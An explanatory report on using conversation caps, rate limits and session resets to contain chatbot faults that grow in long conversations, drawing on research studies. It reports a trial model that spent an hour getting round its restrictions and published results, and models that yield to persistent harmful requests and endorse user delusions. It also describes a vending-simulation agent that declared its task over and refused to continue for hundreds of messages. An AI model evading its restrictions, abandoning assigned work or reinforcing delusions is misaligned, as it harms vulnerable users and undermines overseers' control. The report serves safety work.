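# Conversation Caps, Rate Limits and Session Resets as Emergency Controls on Language Models

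## What the limits are and what they are asked to do

Conversation caps, rate limits and session resets are restrictions that the operator of an AI chatbot can place on how people use it. They don't change the underlying language model, the program that learned to write replies from a vast body of text. Operators often impose these limits for ordinary reasons, such as sharing scarce computing power. They can also use them in an emergency, when a model that many people already rely on turns out to behave badly late in conversations.

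In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler analyzed more than a million words of transcripts from Allan Brooks, a user whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged for nearly a month, including the belief that the fate of the world was in his hands.

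An operator who discovers such a fault would prefer to repair the model, but the model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and retraining and testing it takes far longer than an emergency allows. A limit is part of the surrounding software, so an engineer can switch it on within hours. The limit does not fix the model, and it helps only if restricting the model's use keeps the fault from doing harm.

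### What the model reads before each reply

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. A *session* is one conversation, which starts empty and ends when someone clears its text or abandons it. The *context* is the text the model reads when it writes its next reply, including the conversation so far.

Context matters so much because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as independent and stateless. A conversation exists only because the chat software resends the earlier messages, including the model's replies, with each new message. Anthropic's technical guide *Context windows* describes the same cycle for the Claude models. The model receives the whole history plus the newest message and writes a reply, which becomes part of the input for the next turn.

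At each turn, the model reads the operator's standing instructions and the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. By turn 40 it is reading 39 of them. If reply 12 flattered the user's homemade theory of physics, that flattery is part of the input for replies 13 through 40. A fault could reinforce itself this way, though experiments would have to show how often it does. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills, an effect it calls "context rot".

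A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In the early days of AI chat, a user who filled the window had to start over, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, an Anthropic lesson for the general public. The largest Claude windows now hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears even that limit, the software can ask the model to summarize the history and then replace the history with the summary, which developers call compaction. A conversation can therefore continue more or less indefinitely, and it has a fixed end only if the operator sets one.

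### Three controls and what each restricts

A *conversation cap* is a fixed limit on the number of turns in a session or on how long the session lasts. It restricts how much conversation can build up in the context, but not how much a person uses the chatbot, because they can start a new session immediately. A cap on turns also does not directly limit the amount of text, since a user can paste a hundred pages into the first message.

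A *rate limit* is a maximum number of messages or requests per minute, hour or day, for a user or an account. It restricts how many replies the model gives, whether they are good or bad. On its own, it does not shorten the text the model reads. Someone who reaches a daily limit at turn 80 can return the next morning and continue at turn 81, with the earlier conversation still in the context.

A *session reset* clears the context so that the next message starts a new session. It does not limit the length of a conversation or the number of messages. It removes the earlier replies that might have pulled later ones off course, though how thoroughly it does so depends on the product. Some chatbots keep what Anthropic calls written memory, notes that the model makes in one conversation and the software inserts at the start of the next. If a note records a user's delusion as a fact about the user's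 life, the reset does not remove the delusion. Compaction is even less of a reset, because it is meant to carry the conversation forward.

Operators can combine conversation caps, rate limits and session resets. In February 2023, the rules in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* limited users of the Bing chatbot to five turns a session and 50 a day, with the context cleared between sessions.

All of these are hard limits when the software enforces them regardless of what the user wants, whereas a soft limit is only a suggestion. The version of ChatGPT for users under 18, introduced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), has both kinds. Teenagers see a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), but they can keep going. ChatGPT is unavailable during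 Quiet Hours, which parents can set. California law requires a soft limit. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, the operator of a companion chatbot must remind any user it knows to be a minor to take a break at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Soft limits annoy people less and are easier to impose on everyone, but in an emergency they leave the decision to the user, and a user in Brooks's position may be the person least able to see why stopping would be wise.

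Limits also differ in whom they stop. A cap of 20 turns stops everybody at turn 20, including someone halfway through a harmless tax question. Other limits apply only when there is a sign of trouble. Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse by the user, mainly as part of its research into whether models might have welfare (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). According to Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings.

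In both of these cases the user's conduct triggers the stop. A stop triggered by the model's own misbehavior needs software that can recognize the misbehavior. Software can sometimes do this. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages that ChatGPT sent to Brooks. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that when ChatGPT lets through content it should have blocked, the usual reason is that the classifier, the program that screens the text, has underestimated the content's severity. A limit that applies to everyone needs no detector, so it works even against a fault that nobody has yet learned to recognize. This is a large part of its appeal in the first hours of an emergency, but it also interrupts a great many conversations in which nothing was wrong.

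### Which faults, and what would count as containing them

*Accumulated misbehavior* means faults that become more likely as a conversation gets longer. *Baseline misbehavior* means faults that occur at the same rate in a fresh session. *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* (Parvez, 2026) lists a likely example of each. The first is losing track of instructions in long conversations. A user might mention a nut allergy at the start of an evening's meal planning and receive a recipe with almonds 30 turns later. A shorter conversation would probably have avoided this. The second is made-up sources. A student might open a new session, ask for references on the French Revolution, and get an article that does not exist. Clearing the context would not help, because there was no earlier conversation that could have caused the mistake.

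The two labels describe how often a fault occurs at different points in a conversation, so it takes measurement to tell which one fits. Invented references, for example, are baseline misbehavior only to the extent that they appear as often at turn one as at turn 50. Many faults may be mixtures, with some risk present from the first message and more arriving later. Whether a cap addresses the cause of the trouble or only interrupts it depends on the proportions, which an operator will often not know in the first hours of an emergency.

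A limit contains misbehavior only if it reduces the total number of harmful replies a person receives across all sessions. The most natural measure, the average per session, is misleading because it can fall while the total stays the same. Suppose a person exchanges 60 turns with a chatbot in one evening session and receives three harmful replies. The operator then caps sessions at five turns. The next evening, the same person spreads 60 turns over twelve sessions and again receives three harmful replies. The average has fallen from three per session to a quarter, but the total is still three.

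Counting this way also includes harm that a limit might itself cause. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that some risks emerge only across separate conversations. One chat may contain subtle signs of harmful intent, and a later one may contain a request that looks harmless to a model that has not seen the first. A reset erases the warning signs along with whatever was causing the model to go wrong. To preserve some of the information that would otherwise be lost, OpenAI now has a model write short notes on safety-relevant matters, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when a serious concern arises.

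To work "reliably", a limit has to be effective on people who want to go on and who immediately paste the old conversation into a new session or move to another account. Most people who stop at a cap would have stopped soon anyway and were in little danger, so an average over all users can hide a complete failure among the few who persist. An operator could cut harmful replies to zero by switching the service off, so any reduction has to be weighed against the useful conversations that the limit prevents.

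### Why financial markets are the comparison

Chatbots are too new, and their operators publish too little, for their record alone to show whether such limits work. Stock exchanges have publicly halted trading by rule for decades, with every price on record. They also face similar feedback, because a falling price can prompt sales that push it down further, much as a chatbot's bad reply enters the context of its next one. The New York Stock Exchange adopted the first circuit breakers in response to the crash of October 1987. Other exchanges followed, most of them after 2000. In *Circuit Breakers*, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues surveyed trading venues around the world in 2016, and 38 of the 44 that responded (86%) used circuit breakers, up from 60% in a 2008 survey. Those figures use a broad definition that includes nearly every automatic safeguard against sudden price moves, and 28 of the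 72 venues approached in 2016 did not respond. Wide adoption shows only that exchanges believe in these rules. Economists disagree about whether the rules work, and Clapham and colleagues cite some studies in which volatility rose after a halt and others in which it fell.

This report uses the market terms narrowly. A *trading halt* is a temporary stop to trading in one security, such as a single company's shares, or in a whole market. An official may order one at their discretion. A *circuit breaker* is a trading halt that starts automatically when a price or an index crosses a set level. A *price limit* forbids trades beyond a set price but lets trading continue within it. A *volatility interruption*, common in Europe, halts continuous trading in one security for a few minutes and usually ends with an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and executes them at a single price. Among the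 chatbot controls, a stop triggered by a detected fault is most like a circuit breaker, although a circuit breaker stops every trader at once. A conversation cap is less similar because it takes effect at a certain length whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Market researchers have also named ways a stop can misfire. In the *magnet effect*, activity speeds up toward a limit because people expect to be stopped there. *Displacement* is the movement of restricted activity to another venue, account, product or time. *Gaming* is deliberately using a limit's known rules for advantage, or obeying them while defeating their purpose. A stop can also make trading more expensive, which shows up as a wider *bid-ask spread*, the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest a seller will accept.

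## When a cap lowers risk: the arithmetic

A conversation cap changes only how much conversation lies behind each turn. A short calculation shows when that is enough to lower the risk.

Let p(t) be the chance that turn t produces a fault, given that the session has been free of faults until then. The chance that the turn goes well is 1 − p(t). Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that the whole session goes well, so the chance of at least one fault in a session of n turns is

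1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n)).

The formula comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before it fails. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to how long language models stick to a correct answer while a user argues against it. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses a version of it for the first unsafe reply in a conversation. The condition "free of faults until then" allows each turn to depend on the ones before it. It also means that some otherwise useful data can't be used directly in the formula. For example, Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, counted unsafe replies at every depth, including those that came after an earlier unsafe reply.

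### Fifty turns in one session or in ten

Suppose a person exchanges 50 turns with a chatbot in one evening, either in a single session or, under a five-turn cap, in ten sessions. Assume for now that every reset clears everything and that the person continues after each one. The percentages in this example are illustrations, not estimates for any real product.

If every turn carries a risk of 0.2%, the risk over the evening's 50 turns is about 9.5% however they are divided into sessions, because the calculation multiplies the same 50 numbers. A cap does not reduce this baseline misbehavior.

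If the risk is instead 0.04% times the turn number, it reaches 2% on turn 50, and the chance of at least one fault in a single 50-turn session is about 40%. The cap keeps the risk on each turn at or below 0.2%, which lowers the chance of at least one fault over the same 50 turns to about 6%.

A cap helps less when the risk stops rising early in a conversation. If the risk is 0.1% on the first turn, 0.2% on the second and 0.3% from the third turn on, the cap lowers the evening's risk only from about 14% to 11%, because three of the five turns it allows still carry the full risk.

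A cap can also raise risk. If the first turn carries a risk of 1% and every later turn 0.1%, one long session has a risk of about 6% and ten short ones about 13%, because the riskier first turn happens ten times. Some models do fail early. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), models played a 20-step game in which they could take a small reward immediately or wait for a larger one. They took the small reward at some point in about 18% of runs, including about 6% in which they took it at the outset.

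These figures make the cap look better than it is, because someone who starts a new session usually has to explain again what the conversation was about. If that takes one turn per restart, 50 useful turns become 62 turns over 13 sessions.

| Risk per turn | One session | Sessions of five | Sessions of five, with re-explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% throughout | 9.5% | 9.5% | 12% |
| 0.04% times the turn number | 40% | 6% | 7% |
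| 0.1%, 0.2%, then 0.3% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| 1%, then 0.1% | 6% | 13% | 16% |

One extra turn per session cancels the cap's entire benefit if the risk levels off at turn three, but has little effect if the risk keeps climbing.

A tighter cap isn't always safer, either. Suppose the risk is 0.05% a turn up to turn 20 and 1% a turn after that. Without a cap, the risk over the 50 turns is about 27%. A cap at 30 turns lowers it to 11%, and a cap at 20 lowers it to 2.5%. A cap at five also gives 2.5%, so an operator who goes from 20 to five annoys many more people without lowering the risk. An operator who doesn't yet know where the risk starts to rise has reason to start with a low cap and loosen it later.

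The formula treats a session as spoiled at its first fault and ignores what comes next, but Allan Brooks's trouble was weeks of bad replies. Suppose each reply has a 0.2% risk of being the first fault, and every later reply in that session is then faulty too. The person can expect about 2.5 faulty replies in one session of 50 turns, but only 0.3 across ten sessions of five. The chance of meeting at least one is 9.5% in both cases, so the cap doesn't prevent faults from starting. It does cut the expected number of harmful replies by seven-eighths, which is the aim of containment.

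### Why averages can mislead

Operators can't infer how risk changes during a conversation directly from their records, because some conversations are riskier than others. Suppose half of all conversations have a 2% risk of a first fault on every turn and the other half have a 0.02% risk. On turn 1 the average risk is about 1%. By turn 50 most of the risky conversations have already gone wrong, so those still free of faults are mainly safe ones, and their average risk is about 0.6%. Resets would make no difference here, because each conversation's risk stays constant, but an operator who saw the average fall might conclude that resets do harm.

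The same statistical problem has arisen in research on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant chance of failure per minute of task might explain why agents fail more on longer tasks. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the success curves behind this conclusion can't rule out a risk that rises within each task, however precisely the curves are measured. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation in risk comes from differences between tasks. For five leading models, such runs are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Zhao's analysis covers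 failures to complete tasks, not misbehavior in chat.

Records of ordinary use can also overstate the effect of length. People who reach turn 50 may be having a different kind of conversation from people who stop at turn two, so a high fault rate in later turns may come from the subject rather than the length. A cleaner test is to try the same conversation at several lengths.

### When a reset is incomplete

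The calculations so far assume that a new session carries nothing over from the last one. Engineers make the same assumption about restarting software that deteriorates as it runs. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) models a system whose failure rate climbs with running time and returns to zero after each restart, though restarting reduces availability.

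Many repairs are less thorough than that. Reliability theory describes them using a "virtual age", which a repair may reduce without bringing it back to zero (*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, 2007). In one model, due to Kijima, each repair multiplies the virtual age by a fraction. A fraction of zero represents the best possible repair, and a fraction of one leaves the system just as it was before (*On the Decreasing Failure Rate property for general counting process*, 2012).

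For a chatbot, the virtual age is the number of turns whose influence is still present. Suppose the risk of each turn is 0.04% times the turn number, and each new session starts with half the count at which the previous one ended. The first session ends at five, so the second starts at 2.5 and ends at 7.5, and the third starts at 3.75. After a few more resets, every session starts at nearly five, which makes its first turn about as risky as the sixth turn of a fresh conversation. The evening's risk is about 13%, compared with 6% with clean resets and 40% without a cap. If four-fifths of the count carries over, the risk is about 25%. If all of it carries over, the risk returns to 40%, and the cap inconveniences the person without making the conversation safer.

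The figure of one half is only an assumption. A one-line summary might preserve most of what was pulling the model off course, or almost none of it, and we can only find out by experiment.

Earlier conversation can get into a new session in several ways:

- *Stored memory.* A saved memory in ChatGPT outlives the chat it came from, so that deleting the chat doesn't remove it, according to OpenAI. Claude can search a user's past chats, and Anthropic suggests asking it to "continue where we left off".
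- *Pasted summaries.* People can ask for a summary before the cap and paste it in afterwards. They can even take it to a competitor. Anthropic supplies a ready-made request for getting another company's chatbot to list everything it remembers about a user, so that the user can bring the list to Claude.
- *Files.* ChatGPT can draw on files and connected email as well as on past chats, as OpenAI explains. If a chatbot has helped someone write forty pages about a new theory of physics, uploading the document brings the chatbot's earlier praise back in the form of the user's own work.

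An operator who wants a clean reset would have to switch off stored memory and perhaps file uploads. Stopping users from pasting in text would be much harder. Switching off everything would also remove the safety notes that OpenAI deliberately carries between conversations.

### What a rate limit bounds

A rate limit can slow a session down without shortening it. If a quota makes the person with the rising risk spread the same 50-turn session over two days, the chance of a fault is still 40%. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI companies should handle incidents, also separates rate limits from session resets. It puts limits on the number of prompts among restrictions on how often people can use a model, and session resets among restrictions on what the model can do.

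A rate limit bounds the number of attempts. If each turn carries a 0.1% risk of a fault, a million people taking 50 turns a day meet 50,000 faults a day. Halving the quota cuts that to 25,000, but only if everyone had been using the full quota. The effect is weaker on one person's chance of meeting at least one fault in a month, which falls from about 78% to 53%.

When a service has many users, even a very small risk produces many cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. They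 calculate that this rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations a day out of a hundred million. No quota that leaves a service usable will bring that number near zero.

Slowing use reduces the number of faults before a repair if the repair time doesn't depend on traffic. That number is the faults per day multiplied by the days the repair takes, so if engineers need a week, halving the quota prevents 175,000 of the 350,000 faults in the example. But if the company acts only after a thousand complaints, halving the traffic may double the wait, leaving as many people harmed as before.

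*Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which the time is used well. Unknown users are using agents to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company limits prompts per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and keeps the limit for several months while investigators find the culprits.

Rate limits have been tested against computer viruses. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* starts from the observation that viruses spread far faster than people can respond. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program that lets a computer contact its five most recent partners freely but only about one new machine per second. Further requests wait in a queue, and when the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all new connections. It stopped a real worm, Nimda, in under a second. Ordinary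 users would seldom notice the program, because they rarely contact new machines faster than the limit allows, and a wrongly suspected request is usually only delayed briefly.

The throttle works so well because worms act much faster than people. An AI agent acting on its own may also stand out by its speed. But someone becoming delusional doesn't necessarily type faster than someone planning a wedding, so a quota tight enough to slow the first person will also slow the second.

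Time also helps only if someone is monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built to work alone for long periods. During one evaluation, it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted results on a public site. Because few people had access and staff were monitoring its use, the company could pause the trial, turn the incidents into new tests, retrain the model and add a monitor before restoring access. Limited access kept the problem small in the meantime, but the monitoring and repairs made the model safer.

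### What harmless conversations lose

Few conversations are long enough to reach a cap. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 chatbot conversations, has a median of two turns and an average of 4.62. In the 4,000 live customer-service chats in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the median was three user turns, and only about one chat in twenty reached ten. A ten-turn cap can therefore appear to cause almost no disruption.

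A cap often stops the people who get the most out of the chatbot. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) describes a shift toward sustained work such as coding, research and planning, in which the user's goals develop over many turns. Very few of the conversations a cap interrupts will be dangerous. As a rough illustration, suppose that one in twenty of 100 million daily conversations, or five million, reaches the cap. Even if those five million included all 76,000 of the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues projected, more than 98% of the interrupted conversations would not be severe cases.

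These users lose the useful part of the context. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an app that used a small model on a phone to write puzzles. Its developers started a new session after every five puzzles to keep the quality up, but each time the model lost the record of which attempts the app had already rejected. They decided the fresh start was worth it, which is plausible for puzzles that have little to do with one another. A programmer on the tenth turn of tracing a bug is worse off, because the model may well begin the new session by proposing a fix that has already failed.

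## Experiments on how behavior changes as conversations lengthen

Researchers have tracked the behavior of language models in conversations of up to about 200 turns. Whether and how quickly it got worse depended heavily on what the user was doing. It worsened fastest when simulated users kept pressing a harmful request.

### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis tested three models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, for medical guidance that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the request, so neither side was more capable. The classifier Llama Guard 4 labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

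Salmani and Lewis measure depth in messages rather than turns. The opening request is depth 0, the model's first reply is depth 1, and the user's answer is depth 2, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

For short conversations, the researchers built full trees. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two answers to each, and the branching continued to depth 11, which gave 2,048 complete conversations per tree. They built ten trees for each model and request. A full tree to depth 101 would be too large to generate, so for long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request.

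| Share of replies labeled safe | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline happened early. On average, the share of safe replies fell by about nine percentage points a turn up to the sixth reply, and by less than half a point a turn after that. The decline began around depth 3 or 4 (the second or third turn), so even a five-turn cap would allow much of it.

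By a rough calculation, capping sessions at five turns could cut unsafe replies by nearly two-thirds. Suppose the share of unsafe replies rises evenly from zero on turn one to 50% on turn six, and then to 70% by turn 50. One 50-turn session would contain about 28 unsafe replies, while ten five-turn sessions would contain about ten in total, if each reset erased the effects of earlier turns. But a person looking for dangerous information may need only one unsafe reply, and would still get one per five-turn session on average.

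Llama Guard labeled many of the simulated user's early messages unsafe. After depth 30 or 40, it labeled about half or more of the user's messages safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis think earlier requests and concessions, which stay in the context, may make further concessions more likely. They also warn that a message can look harmless by itself and still pursue the original aim.

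The experiment can't show that length alone causes the decline, because every extra turn was also another attempt. Someone who made 51 attempts in 51 fresh sessions might succeed sometimes too. In four of the six cases, the first reply was safe essentially every time (first column of the table), so repeating the opening request word for word in new sessions would rarely have worked. A real person would reword it, though, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. Salmani and Lewis therefore describe their result as a decline under sustained persistence, not as an effect of turn count.

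Caution is also warranted because the results rest on two requests and one automated judge, whose labels may themselves change as the conversation becomes more hostile. The models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Drift that leveled off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against the common view that models wander further from their instructions with every turn. Before a model writes each word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same conversation as the model they were testing and compared the two sets of probabilities. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ more. A high value means that the model behaves differently from GPT-4.1, but not necessarily that it behaves badly.

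The experiments used two kinds of task. In an eight-turn writing exercise, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points within a word limit, while new instructions called for a chattier tone and personal anecdotes. The more realistic task came from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with shops and airlines. The models under test played the customers, so the experiment measured whether they stuck to the customer's goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

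In both tasks the divergence moved up and down without a lasting rise. Dongre and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

next divergence = current divergence + systematic push + random noise − effect of any reminder

If the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, it hovers around a resting level. That level was estimated by plotting the change from each turn to the next against the current divergence, fitting a straight line, and finding the point where the expected change is zero.

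They also tested reminders, restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer-service conversations. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12% for the three models, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of five. With reminders, the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

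The estimates of resting levels are less reliable than the averages. Most of the fitted lines have a slope near −1, so the next turn's divergence barely depends on the current one. Random scatter around a fixed average would give the same slope. The fits are therefore consistent with no trend, but they are weak evidence that anything pulls a straying model back. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope is −2.4. Taken literally, this means that each departure from the estimated resting level of 17.6 would lead to a larger one in the opposite direction, so the model would never settle there.

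If harmful behavior followed the same flat pattern, a cap would accomplish almost nothing. But these conversations were short, and a customer returning a keyboard has no reason to push for anything dangerous. The findings are also more consistent with those of Salmani and Lewis than they first appear, since in both cases little changed from turn to turn after the first few. However, the models settled at different levels, and stability is reassuring only if the behavior at that level is acceptable.

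### What the conversation is about

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes, in three models. They recorded them while the models answered questions normally and while the models played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The difference between the average activations in the two cases defines a direction, called the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position along it shows how closely the model is keeping to its usual role as a helpful assistant.

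Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models being tested stayed close to their usual role throughout conversations about coding or help with writing. All three moved steadily away from that role when a user was working through emotional problems or pressing the model about its own nature and awareness.

The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This suggests that the model responds mainly to the latest message and that earlier turns have little cumulative effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because users' messages also depend on how the conversation has gone.

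Longer conversations can also reverse a harmful change in a model's behavior. In one case, Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a criminal character, and it consistently gave unethical answers. After they asked it a series of ordinary practical questions, its replies moved back toward the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in about half of the repeated trials.

Leaving the usual role doesn't always do harm. In a separate test, the further a model's first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often it answered a harmful question on the second turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles are about equally far from the assistant. Some of the longer case studies ended badly. Qwen assured a user that they were not losing touch with reality, although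 their family was worried about them, and Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The three models have between 27 and 70 billion parameters, and none was a leading model when Lu and colleagues tested it. If newer models behave similarly, a cap on turns would interrupt many coding sessions in which nothing was going wrong. It would also help distressed users less than hoped, because their first message in a new session could start the drift again.

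Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested stronger models under a different kind of pressure. They asked a model for its position on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had a second model argue with it for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position on 55% of the questions after a two-sided debate, and on 73% when its opponent tried to persuade it with information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position on 25% and 27%, respectively.

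Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied taking a side. The models' stated positions shifted in the first few rounds and then mostly settled, but their choice of tools kept changing as the argument went on. One conversation can therefore contain both a fault that levels off early and a fault that keeps growing, and a cap would do more to limit the one that keeps growing.

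Reading alone can change a model's stated positions. When Geng and colleagues had models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, the models changed their positions on 7% to 27% of survey questions, with Grok 4 changing the most. The shift generally grew as models read more writing by conservatives, while any shift from writing by progressives tended to come early. A cap on turns would not prevent these shifts, because it doesn't limit how much text a user can paste.

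### Conversations with users who have delusions

We may learn little about Allan Brooks and people like him from simulated arguments. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All 19 people's logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

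The median conversation had only 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations held most of the text. Each person had about 250 conversations on average. A cap would have cut the longest ones short, but participants' delusions grew across many sessions, and some participants worked hard to connect those sessions. One had the chatbot describe its own personality, then pasted the description into new conversations and kept refining it.

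Some kinds of messages were much more common in long conversations. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Chatbots' claims to be conscious also preceded longer conversations. People may keep talking to a chatbot because it says it loves them, so an operator can't conclude from these results that length produces these faults. Flattery, by contrast, appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, which leaves little room for it to become more common as conversations lengthen.

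Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *DelusionEval*, using the same conversation at several lengths. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the conversations of 18 such users and had current models answer each user message, with the real conversation up to that point as context. They did not add the new answers to the conversation, so every model received the same history. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, they repeated the test with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation added before the excerpt.

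When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with only the excerpt as context and 41.1% of the time with 350 more messages, or roughly 175 turns.

One possible reason is imitation, since the added history includes the original chatbot's bad replies. Moore, Mock and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length while allowing for how often the same behavior had already appeared. Each additional 100 messages still had these effects:

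- *Delusional replies*, such as endorsing a user's delusion or claiming to be conscious, became about 4 percentage points more common.
- *Relational replies*, such as professing love or friendship, became about 6 points more common.
- *Discouragement of self-harm or violence* became about 4 points less common.

The experiments showed no clear effect of conversation length on flattery or on active help with self-harm and violence. Flattery therefore seems to be present from the start of conversations in both studies, while romance and delusion seem to build up at least partly as conversations lengthen.

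The rise is real but slow. Four points per 100 messages is less than a tenth of a point per turn, about a hundredth of the early rate in the experiment with persistent users. The rate was also high to begin with, since the short history would be expected to produce nearly three-quarters as many failures to discourage self-harm as the long one. A cap of a few dozen turns could prevent much of the increase, but most of the failures would remain.

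The test was partly artificial because GPT-4o had written most of the earlier replies, so GPT-5.4 was continuing a conversation that it might never have produced. Moore, Mock and colleagues also didn't include an equally long but harmless history for comparison, so they can't say whether the amount of text or its content worsened the model's behavior. This distinction matters less to an operator than to a scientist, because a reset removes both.

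The choice of model mattered much more than the length of the history. In the standard test, GPT-5.4 endorsed users' delusions in 1.2% of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the excerpts were chosen for the original chatbot's bad behavior. But an operator with access to a safer model might reduce harm more by switching to it than by shortening conversations.

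A longer history can also help a model detect that something is wrong. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who progresses from odd experiences to psychosis. No early message is alarming on its own. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem.

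Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6. Two versions of GPT-5.1 reached it on days 7 and 14. Six other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took at least 21 days, and the remaining four never reached it. Only two of the 15 models would have reached it within a five-turn session.

However, the later messages were more disturbing, so a model might have reacted just as well to message 21 without seeing the first 20. Sterna and colleagues did not test late messages in isolation, and they ran each model through the script only once. They also found that recognizing a crisis doesn't ensure a useful response. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the user as unwell from day 21, but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot.

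### Agents on long tasks

Agents can work through thousands of messages with no person pushing them. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models from 2024 and early 2025 ran a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Every model failed in some runs.

The usual cause was a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email would give an expected delivery date, and the agent would try to stock the machine that morning, a few hours before the goods arrived. One agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It refused to continue the task from message 391 until the run ended at message 1,076.

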